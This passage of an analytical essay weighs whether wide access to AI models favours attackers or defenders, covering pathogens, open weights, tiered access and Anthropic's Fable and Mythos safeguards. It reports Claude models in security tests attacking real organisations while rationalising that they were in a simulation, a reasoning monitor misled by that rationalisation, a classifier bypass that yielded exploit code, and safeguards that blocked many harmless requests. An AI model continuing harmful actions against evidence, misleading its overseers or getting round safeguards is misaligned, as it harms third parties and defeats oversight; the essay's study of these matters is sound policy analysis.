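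O'Keefe's last objection is that the worst wars have become deadlier even though the average has not. The graph shows no conflict before 1600 that killed more than 100 per 100,000 people worldwide, but several in each century since. A commenter gave a different explanation, which O'Keefe called a good point. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population but hardly affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the world at once. Wars may therefore have become larger without becoming more destructive for the countries that fight them.

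Even if O'Keefe is wrong about states, the graph is weak evidence about who should have AI, because it mostly shows deaths caused by armies. The dispute over access is largely about individuals and small groups, and technology has clearly increased the harm they can do. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, which 19 men with swords could not have done.

Governments also restricted the most dangerous weapons during the period the record covers. No private group has ever had a nuclear bomb, partly because governments guarded the materials. A low number of deaths under those restrictions isn't evidence that people would be equally safe without them. The graph also couldn't include a disaster that destroyed civilisation, because nobody would be left to record it.

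Tabarrok's argument is still a good reply to anyone who assumes that every powerful new tool must favour attackers, since people could have made the same prediction about cheap computers and been mostly wrong. It shifts the burden of proof onto those who expect a disaster, but they can meet it with evidence about a particular weapon.

### Missiles and pathogens

Nuclear weapons are enough to refute the claim that attack can never beat defence. After decades of work, the United States had 44 interceptors in its main system against long-range missiles in 2025, designed to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. New START, the arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, let each side deploy 1,550 warheads. A defence that stopped 99 percent of them would still let about 15 through. A bank would be satisfied with a filter that caught 99 percent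 of fraudulent payments, but 15 nuclear explosions would be among the worst disasters in history.

Warheads are harder to intercept above the atmosphere because there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many cheap decoys, and the defender has to work out which objects are warheads or fire at all of them. Better computers help the defender sort the objects, but they also help the attacker design better decoys.

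In some cases, offence may remain more powerful than defence however much effort goes into defence. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers it possible that no technology will ever protect against nuclear weapons.

Engineered pathogens could be worse than missiles in one respect, because a contagious disease spreads without further work by the attacker. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every week. After 14 weeks there would be about 1.6 million infections, and after 20 weeks more than 100 million. A real outbreak would slow as people became immune or stayed at home, but a defence that arrives a few weeks late may have to contain an outbreak many times larger.

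Scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the company Moderna settled on a vaccine design about two days later. Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine in December, nearly 11 months after the sequence came out. By then about 1.5 million people had died, according to official counts. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only about two days, because testing, manufacturing and delivering the vaccine took up almost all the rest of the time.

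Giving everybody an excellent AI biologist therefore wouldn't protect them the way giving everyone a software patch does. A person at home with a perfect vaccine design still has no factory to make it, and would be unwise to inject an untested product. Governments could also install indoor air filters and stockpile masks before an attack, and these can protect people even against germs that nobody has identified yet. In the long run, such measures might give defenders the advantage in biology as well. But someone would still have to pay for and install millions of air filters, however widely available AI models were.

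### Is biology an exception?

In January 2024, LeCun said that language models gave would-be attackers nothing useful. He told TIME that a RAND study had found that the models of the time made it no easier to plan a biological attack, because they only repeated what people could find on Google. He accepted that future systems would be "a different story".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. These results don't show that the models would provide such help, and the report found it hard to tell how far practical difficulties, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back. But LeCun's earlier reason for dismissing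 the risk no longer applies.

Zuckerberg treats biology more cautiously than computer security. He calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He wants AI companies to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to limit the production and distribution of dangerous materials. He would also speed up the testing and approval of new treatments, which makes sense because testing took up most of the time needed to develop the first COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

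How well Zuckerberg's reliance on materials would work depends on what keeps people from making a weapon now. *AI and Cheap Weapons* distinguishes weapons that are hard to make because of their materials from those that are hard to make because of the expertise they require. Scarce materials are the main obstacle to nuclear weapons, but biological weapons depend more on expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. It had plenty of money but failed because its members didn't understand what they were doing. If AI supplied that understanding, preventing such weapons would depend more on controlling materials, and those controls might be less effective than they are for uranium.

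The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who took LeCun's side in the 2023 debate, told Griffiths that society has many layers of protection and that an attack would have to get through all of them. Suppose a plot has to overcome four independent obstacles, and each stops nine plots in ten. One plot in 10,000 then succeeds. If AI removes one obstacle, one in 1,000 succeeds. The other three still stop nearly every plot, but the risk is ten times higher, and it rises further if AI also leads more people to try. Mitchell's argument is a good reason to strengthen every layer, and it doesn't depend on well-meaning people having better AI.

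Zuckerberg also writes that if harmful examples start to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". This is reasonable when the early examples are small and the response can be quick. With a contagious disease, the first example might be a pandemic, so waiting for evidence of harm is much riskier for biology than for fraud.

Wroe objected that Zuckerberg's exception for biology undermines his whole strategy, but the exception is smaller than Wroe suggests. Zuckerberg asks for more caution and for controls on materials, yet he still thinks faster science is the long-term answer to dangerous discoveries, and he warns that restricting what individuals can do leads to centralised power. The stronger criticism is that he should make a larger exception. Biology is dangerous because repair is slow, harm spreads by itself and protection has to reach people one at a time. Other fields can share some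 of these features. For example, the damage from a software attack is also slow to repair when it hits hospital equipment that nobody can update.

### Inventions that nobody can defend against

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. Humanity has never drawn a black ball, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody has been especially careful. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot forget an invention at will.

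In his main example, "easy nukes", Nick Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. This is physically impossible, but nobody could have been sure of that before doing the research. Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop their research he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If the government closes physics departments, people will wonder what it is hiding and some will work it out. Banning glass, metal and batteries would mean giving up most of modern life. In the more hopeful version, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance.

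Deutsch told Walker that modern societies raise children so well that at most about one in 100 million becomes a serious danger to society. That would be about 83 people in the world today. Police can cope with them if they have only knives, but with easy nukes they could destroy 83 cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes the way it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which would now be more than 1.2 billion people, or the loss of over half the world's output for more than a decade. He lists three features of the present world that leave it exposed:

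- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who has also written about the hypothesis, uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple, cheap instructions that would let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. Whether such recipes exist depends on physics and biology, not on access policy, but policy can affect how soon people find them and how many could follow them.

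The main difficulty with the claim that attack could never beat defence is that it covers every invention, including those nobody has made yet, so the history of past inventions cannot establish it. The belief that defence wins in the long run is easier to justify. Bostrom himself says that a period of vulnerability ends if people develop affordable protection. Deutsch may be right that every such problem has a solution, but a solution that arrives twenty years after the weapon would be too late for many people.

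Zuckerberg's best example of defence winning in the long run is "verifiably secure" software. Programmers can write a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, which rules out whole classes of flaws. Researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The project took roughly 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI could reduce that work enough to make such proofs practical for ordinary programs. An attacker could still steal a password, deceive an employee or exploit something the specification left out, but could no longer break in just by finding another programming mistake. Nobody can write a comparable proof for the human body, which has no specification and can't be redesigned.

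### Would unstoppable weapons justify concentrating power?

If some weapons can't be blocked, somebody has to keep them out of most people's hands, and whoever does this will be very powerful. In 2026, people on the forum LessWrong argued about how far to take this reasoning. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* takes it nearly to its limit, arguing that control of artificial superintelligence (ASI) by one person or a small group may be the least bad option.

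The author argues against wide access because a superintelligence could improve itself and invent weapons, unlike a firearm, whose power is small and fixed. The author calls it "more like a gun that can turn into a nuke". With many owners, one would probably be vicious enough to use it, and nobody could prepare for every new kind of attack. Preventing misuse would require watching everyone, and whoever did the watching would hold the ultimate power, so power would become concentrated even if the technology were widely shared.

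The author then argues that a single ruler might not be so bad. Most of history's cruel rulers feared rivals, wanted other people's land or labour, or relied on advisers who lied to them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe and rich, and could learn the truth by asking. The author expects such a ruler to become kinder over time, and puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent. In a companion essay, a writer using the name cousin_it takes the more common view that control by one or a few people would probably end terribly.

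The point about surveillance is the strongest part of this case, and supporters of wide access need to answer it. The optimism about rulers is much weaker. The author admits to spending limited time on the question and finding almost no other close analysis of it. The post also rejects wide access because one bad owner among many could ruin everything, yet it accepts a 1 to 10 percent risk that a single ruler would produce a very bad outcome, which is an enormous risk if nobody could ever remove that ruler. A government has some reason to listen to its citizens because it needs their work and taxes, but a ruler with a superintelligence would have no reason except goodwill. The author also accepts that the struggle to become that ruler would favour ruthless people.

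Zuckerberg shows that it would be dangerous for one person to control superintelligence, but it doesn't follow, as he concludes, that everyone should have it. Nor does the danger of everyone having it mean that as few people as possible should control it, as the post argues. Societies have other choices. Democracies keep nuclear weapons from private citizens without giving their leaders unlimited power, since courts, elections and legislatures still apply to the people who command the weapons. Bostrom also describes narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and a small number of closely monitored suppliers for the riskiest services.

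The two sides are closer on present-day AI than on superintelligence. The post's author agrees that wide access to models that can't improve themselves or easily create new weapons might make the world safer, and gives the next generation of open models as an example. The remaining disagreement is about when a model gains either of those abilities and who should decide that it has.

Of the four claims about attack and defence, only the claim that offence could never be more powerful is plainly false. The claim that defence wins in the long run is plausible for software and unproven for biology. Defenders' greater resources protect people when defenders can share protection or respond before the damage is done. The historical record is a reason to ask for evidence before restricting a model, but it cannot show that a model with a new ability is safe. A developer who wants to rely on defence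 therefore has to say what the defence is, who will provide it and whether it will be ready before attackers can use the model.

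## Where AI differs from a tool or a weapon

A rifle, a sack of fertiliser and a warhead do very different amounts of harm, but each has few uses, and making another one takes materials and work. The owner has to supply the skill, the object works for anyone who has that skill, and it doesn't become more powerful over time. AI differs in all these respects. Some of the differences favour wider access, some favour narrower access, and several depend on whether the model is open or closed.

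### One ability with many uses

Banning a nerve agent deprives law-abiding people of almost nothing. AI abilities are more general, and the one that lets a model write software for an insulin pump also lets it write software that steals passwords. Withholding that ability would stop a great deal of useful work, so its generality is a reason for wider access.

Blocking only the harmful uses of an AI model is hard, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Someone who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password has to read public profiles and write a persuasive email, and salespeople do both every day. The harm comes from how the attacker combines these steps, and a model asked to write one email has no information about the other steps. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to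 build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make "a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

Their argument is weaker for abilities with few innocent uses. A sales email and a fraudulent one can be almost identical, but hardly anyone outside a specialised laboratory needs help making a virus more contagious. A developer might therefore try to remove such an ability before publishing a model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested methods for doing this to a finished model. The removal had to withstand attempts to restore the ability and leave other skills intact, including closely related ones. The tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous abilities, such as recalling certain facts. No method met all the requirements.

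Developers may eventually be able to keep selected abilities in separate parts of a model during training and leave those parts out of the published version. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that this has worked only at small scale so far. Even removing an ability completely might not be enough, because a capable model can use information that someone pastes into a prompt. For now, anyone who wants to ban one use of a general model has to monitor how people use it or stop the harm later, for instance with an email filter.

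### Copies that nobody can recall

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall the copies. This is the main argument for testing a model before publishing its weights, and it was also the main argument for withholding the files for printing guns. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that once the weights are published, the developer also permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards or exclude a user.

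Permanence also makes open-weight models more valuable. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company, and AISI notes that the supplier cannot later change or discontinue the model. Free copying lets a university in a poor country use a model it could never have afforded to train. The benefits of a good release therefore last as long as the harm from a bad one. Permanence justifies more care before publication, but not a general preference for closed models.

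### Skill that comes with the product

An AI model can supply much of the skill that its user lacks. Buying a gun doesn't make someone a good shot, and bomb-makers have killed themselves while following written instructions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which novices tried to solve difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts with internet access on three of the four sets of problems for which expert scores were available.

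The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so a version that needed less guidance might have helped the novices more.

Solving a problem on a screen is still easier than growing cells in a laboratory, where a beginner can contaminate a sample or misjudge a step. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks without human guidance, and the researchers chose at random who could use AI. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole procedure. The models were from mid-2025, so newer ones may help more, but the result supports Melanie Mitchell's point that an attack has to get through several layers of difficulty.

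Computer attacks require no laboratory work. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan play down this change. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools because defenders know their own systems best. This is good evidence that a powerful search tool need not favour attackers. But specialists mostly still had to work out how to exploit the flaws these tools found, and the Firefox result suggests AI can now do much of that work too.

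The skill that AI supplies can also help defenders, such as a small clinic that has never had a security expert. This is a reason to widen access where defenders lack knowledge and can act on good advice, but to narrow it where attackers' incompetence has been the public's main protection, as it was with Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons.

### Refusing a request

A rifle fires for anyone who pulls the trigger, but a developer can train a model to decline some requests. The developer of a closed model can also look for misuse afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and in some cases informed the authorities. A gun maker has no comparable way to see what a customer is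 doing or stop it. The report covers only the misuse Anthropic noticed, so it cannot show how much the company missed.

A model's refusals can obstruct honest people, as Hugging Face found when closed models would not analyse an attack on the company. A determined criminal can also disguise a request. Narayanan and Kapoor think that training a model to refuse creates some friction for casual offenders but cannot be the main defence against serious ones. Still, that friction lets a developer offer millions of people a service that would be too dangerous if it obeyed everyone.

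Users can easily remove refusals from an open-weight model. When AISI tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. Built-in refusal therefore supports the case for wide access to closed models but adds almost nothing to the case for publishing weights.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls this the hardest safeguard to remove after release. But the excluded material may also help doctors and vaccine researchers, so this method too can make a general-purpose model less useful to them.

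### Abilities that get cheaper

Like a rifle, a file of model weights doesn't change with age, but the ability it contains soon stops being rare. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and late 2025. If that continued, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, so the newest abilities were getting cheaper most quickly.

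Some of the decline in price came from cheaper chips and competition. After trying to remove both effects, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone cut the price by a factor of about three a year. Restricting chip sales would do little to stop that part of the decline.

People soon get these abilities on their own machines as well. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real delay may be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. Estimates for open-weight models of any size are similar:

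| Estimate | Ability tested | How far open models trailed closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the gap grew over the summer. Criminals also save money when open models catch up. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later.

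Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that if restricting an AI ability delays its spread by only a few months, governments should concentrate on preparing for it to become common. Falling prices are a strong argument against a permanent ban, which would have to get harsher every year as the ability spread from data centres to ordinary computers. But they are a weak argument against withholding each new model for a few months, because that gives defenders a new lead with every release.

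### Harm that nobody intended

The American gun-rights slogan "guns don't kill people, people do" fits an AI agent less well than a rifle. Its supporters reason that a person chooses each harmful act, so the law should punish that person and leave other owners alone. A rifle does nothing until somebody picks it up, but a person may set an AI agent's goal and then leave it to take hundreds of steps that nobody has approved.

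In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems. All four happened during security tests in which a model was supposed to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Nobody at Anthropic or at the partner that built the tests wanted to attack anyone.

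Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to this operational mistake. When it published its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covered three of them, the company thought the models had mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September after examining the records more closely.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the fictional target had the same name. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that the systems were real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the test from various points. Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence otherwise, and 15 outside systems installed harmful software that it had published.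 When researchers reran parts of this test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing the task, and had been reckless about harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide their actions. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The lower figure is encouraging, though a simulation may not reliably predict what a model will do on the real internet.

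Everyone involved in these tests would have passed a background check, so licensing people by their intentions, as gun laws do, offers little protection against this kind of harm. Outnumbering criminals doesn't help either, because more well-meaning users will run more agents. The incidents are better evidence for limiting what any agent can access, whoever runs it, than for keeping models from the public, which they support only weakly. They happened inside a leading AI company, with the usual security safeguards switched off and the models instructed to hack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

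### Can people keep AI under control as a tool?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. Engineers already manage dangerous machinery with inspections, alarms and circuit breakers, and they can limit a computer program's access to what it needs. The control Narayanan and Kapoor describe doesn't require a person to approve every action, which would waste most of the benefit of automation. They also expect businesses to reject unreliable AI. If a robot broke traffic laws because somebody had told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

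The May 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that earlier inventions helped people think and act, while AI imitates thinking itself, so the history of those inventions may be a poor guide. It disputes the claim that AI will not become much more capable than people assisted by AI, on which much of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control depends. Chess players once made a similar claim. For some years a person working with a computer could beat the best computer playing alone, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing. The essay also argues that competition gives companies a reason to release models that make mistakes.

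*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, cites the chatbot Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. Its developer took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The embarrassing failure did not keep the product off the market, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the robot would suggest.

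A defender of the tool view can answer that supervisors can limit a machine without being better than it at its job. People can unplug a chess program without understanding it, or disconnect a test computer from the internet without understanding the model running on it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. When it tried its newer monitoring systems on the same behaviour, those that can block actions as they happen caught it reliably. On this view, the incidents were industrial accidents, and the remedy is better safety engineering.

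I find that answer persuasive about these particular incidents, but it leaves two problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect trials in less important settings to expose bad behaviour, yet Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning convinced it that the targets were simulated. An AI model can therefore mislead its inspector through its reasoning, which a faulty tool cannot do.

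Control also depends on the operator wanting to exercise it. A careful company can isolate an agent and shut it off, but a person who downloads a model can run it without any safeguards. The view that AI is a tool therefore supports wide access to closed models better than it supports publishing the weights of highly capable agents.

### Electricity and the combustion engine

Narayanan and Kapoor would sooner compare AI with electricity than with a weapon. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes them as grouping AI with electricity, the car and the internet. The comparison with electricity favours wide access, since people can use electricity without passing a background check. It also suggests that change will be gradual. American factories took about four decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to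 adopt AI slowly too.

Slow adoption of AI may protect workers from sudden job losses, but it doesn't protect victims of crime because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse therefore has to rest on better defences, and the history of electricity does little to support it. Electricity kills people mostly through fires and shocks, and a mains connection gives a criminal hardly any ability to harm strangers in another country.

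The combustion engine is a better comparison for AI misuse. Robbers have escaped in cars, armies have put engines in tanks, and terrorists have filled trucks with explosives. Governments responded by licensing drivers, registering vehicles and eventually requiring safer designs, while leaving engines on general sale. This is a reasonable precedent for wide access with rules, though the rules took a long time to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

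Cars are easier to police than AI models. A car has a number plate, can be in only one place at a time, and doesn't teach its driver how to commit a crime. People accept cars even though road crashes kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year. Societies can absorb that toll partly because the deaths come from thousands of separate crashes, which don't spread from town to town. An engineered disease would spread, and a law modelled on the driving licence would do little to help after that.

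## What proportionate limits on access would look like

How strict a limit on an AI model should be depends first on the most harm that one user could do with it.

### Ten attackers among ten million users

Suppose 10 million people use a model, and one in a million of them tries to commit mass murder with it. If the model lets each of these ten attackers kill 10 people, 100 people die. With the same users and the same motives, a million people die if the model lets each attacker kill 100,000.

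The toll is a product of three numbers:

deaths = users × share who attack × deaths per attacker

A background check reduces the share of users who attack. A very good check might exclude nine attackers in ten, which would cut the two tolls from 100 and 1 million deaths to 10 and 100,000. But deaths per attacker can differ ten-thousandfold between models, so the stronger model with a check would still lead to a thousand times as many deaths as the weaker one without. Evidence about what a model lets malicious people do therefore matters much more than arguments about how few of them there are.

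The sum leaves out the model's benefits, society's defences and the harm the ten attackers could have done without AI. Including these can change the answer. Suppose medical uses of either model save one life per 10,000 users, defences stop nine attacks in ten, and the remaining attacker could have killed four people without AI.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if all ten attacks succeed | 100 | 1,000,000 |
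| Deaths if defences stop nine of them | 10 | 100,000 |
| Deaths that the model added | 6 | 99,996 |
| Lives saved by medical uses | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On these figures, withholding either model would result in 1,000 deaths, but it would save only 6 lives for the weaker model and nearly 100,000 for the stronger one. Defences would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attacks for the release of the stronger model to break even.

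The developer could also offer the stronger model only to 10,000 medical researchers. If they were as likely to be malicious as anyone else, there would be a 1 percent chance that at least one of them was an attacker, and they might produce most of the medical benefit. This is the basic case for tiered access, which gives users different capabilities based on checks of who they are and what they need.

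Real estimates are much less certain than this. Nobody knows what share of users would attempt mass murder or can be sure how many people an unprecedented attack would kill. Testing a model can at least narrow the range of estimates for the harm it makes possible.

### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that access adds beyond what attackers could have done anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed that analysts first name a specific threat, then assess how serious it already was without open models and how well existing defences handled it. Only then would analysts look for evidence that open models made the threat worse, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. Most of the earlier misuse studies they examined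 had skipped some of these steps. For example, researchers might show that a model provides dangerous information but not check whether people could find it with a search engine.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

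That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of the time, but the evidence has since changed. The change is clearest in computer security, where open models can now write working attacks and criminals are using them. The evidence in biology is mixed, since AI has helped novices more clearly with problems on a computer than with laboratory work. Analysts in 2026 can no longer assume that a new open model adds nothing, although it still adds little for many uses.

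Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If each new model makes attacks 10 percent more effective than the last one did, every release looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but ten releases make attacks about 2.6 times as effective. A regulator who compares each model only with the one before it would approve all ten. It would be better to assess both the risk each release adds and the total increase since a fixed date.

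### A rule for spreading and withholding

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that society spread technologies that favour defenders and withhold those that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues group advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because it can both strengthen a country and cause mass destruction.

The rule gives sensible results for encryption, which mostly protects its users, and for warheads. It does not cover technologies that favour attackers without threatening a catastrophe, such as voice imitation used for fraud. For those, a government has to compare ordinary losses with ordinary benefits, as it does for cars.

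A general-purpose model is harder to classify. The same model might help a browser maker fix flaws within days and help a terrorist make a pathogen that no vaccine could stop in time. Applying the rule to the whole model means either giving up the fixes or accepting the risk of the pathogen. Applying it to each ability separately avoids this choice, but so far that works only for closed models, whose developers can block some requests. With open weights, developers have to decide whether to publish the model based on its most dangerous ability.

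The main options in force or under discussion in 2026 differ in who gets the dangerous abilities and in what anyone can do after a mistake.

| Option | Who gets the most dangerous abilities | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Public model with safeguards | Nobody, if the safeguards hold | The developer can tighten the safeguards |
| Vetted access | Approved organisations | The developer can cut off a customer |
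| Early access for defenders | Defenders first, others later | The developer can postpone the wider release |
| Testing before weights are released | Nobody, if testers catch them | Nobody can recall the model |
| Open release without testing | Everyone | Nobody can recall the model |

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable as the version for everyone, with strong safeguards in computer security and biology, and Mythos as the version for organisations that apply and pass a check. Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, small AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. The classifiers block attempts to write attack code or test a network by breaking into it, along with most biology research. An older Claude model answers instead, according to *Claude Mythos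 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The first part of the proportionality test is whether a limit on access reduces harm. When Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged that breaking the model's security safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Amazon researchers soon found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both versions worldwide for almost three weeks.

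Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic added that government testers had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This is good evidence that the safeguards stop most attempts, though testing known techniques cannot show how well they would withstand an unknown one.

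The suspension does badly on the second part of the test, which is whether a milder limit would have worked as well. Anthropic maintained that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. If so, the government could have ordered a better classifier by a deadline and left the rest of the service running. Defenders of the suspension could reply that officials had to act before they knew how serious the problem was. That would justify a pause of a few days more easily than one of three weeks.

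The most visible loss from limits on access is the refusal of harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's original safeguards activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, which could still mean nearly 50,000 sessions in every million. The classifier that allowed the suspension to end flagged more harmless coding requests than the earlier safeguards had. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 percent but continued to bar virology and toxicology. Version 5.1 began to allow some searches for software flaws. In early tests, version 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer security requests and 40 percent fewer biology requests than 5.1.

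Anthropic considers the safeguards in 5.2 as robust as those in 5.1. If that is right, a large share of the earlier blocks prevented nothing dangerous, and a milder limit protected just as well. But protection may have weakened in ways the company's tests missed, so outsiders have reason to repeat those tests.

Customers also lose some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps what people write to Fable for 30 days to check for misuse, although *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned system that would let businesses store the records themselves. A law firm or a hospital may reasonably decline these terms.

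Hendrycks and colleagues regard training a model to refuse harmful requests as a fairly tidy technical problem, but they count checking customers' identities among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear solution. A buyer can appear legitimate, as Breivik did when he used a bogus farm to buy fertiliser. Providers can rely less on such checks by approving tasks instead of people. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's business customers can use a separate service to have Mythos scan their code for flaws without joining the verification programme.

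### Early access for defenders

Giving defenders a model first is the easiest limit to justify, because it ends by itself and the public benefits from the wait. About 150 organisations received the original Mythos preview from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. A version with safeguards reached the public less than three months later. During the June suspension, American organisations that run critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos before anyone else.

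Mozilla has used successive Claude models to search its Firefox browser for bugs. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Pogorelec that each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Mozilla's measures of discovery. Early access was clearly useful to Mozilla, but it has to be repeated because each new model can find flaws that the last one missed.

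An unnamed security firm found that one in six of the confirmed flaws discovered by Mythos 5.2, the newest model, had escaped every other leading model the firm tested. At least one of those other models had found each of the rest. If attackers could use the other models freely, withholding Mythos would have denied them only a sixth of these flaws in that firm's software. That sixth may still include a flaw that lets someone into a hospital's systems, but the result supports a short delay much better than a long one.

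Early access is fair only if the right defenders get it. Large companies have staff to fill in applications, while many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. A proportionate scheme would invite those volunteers, pay for their use of the model, and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company that developed it.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

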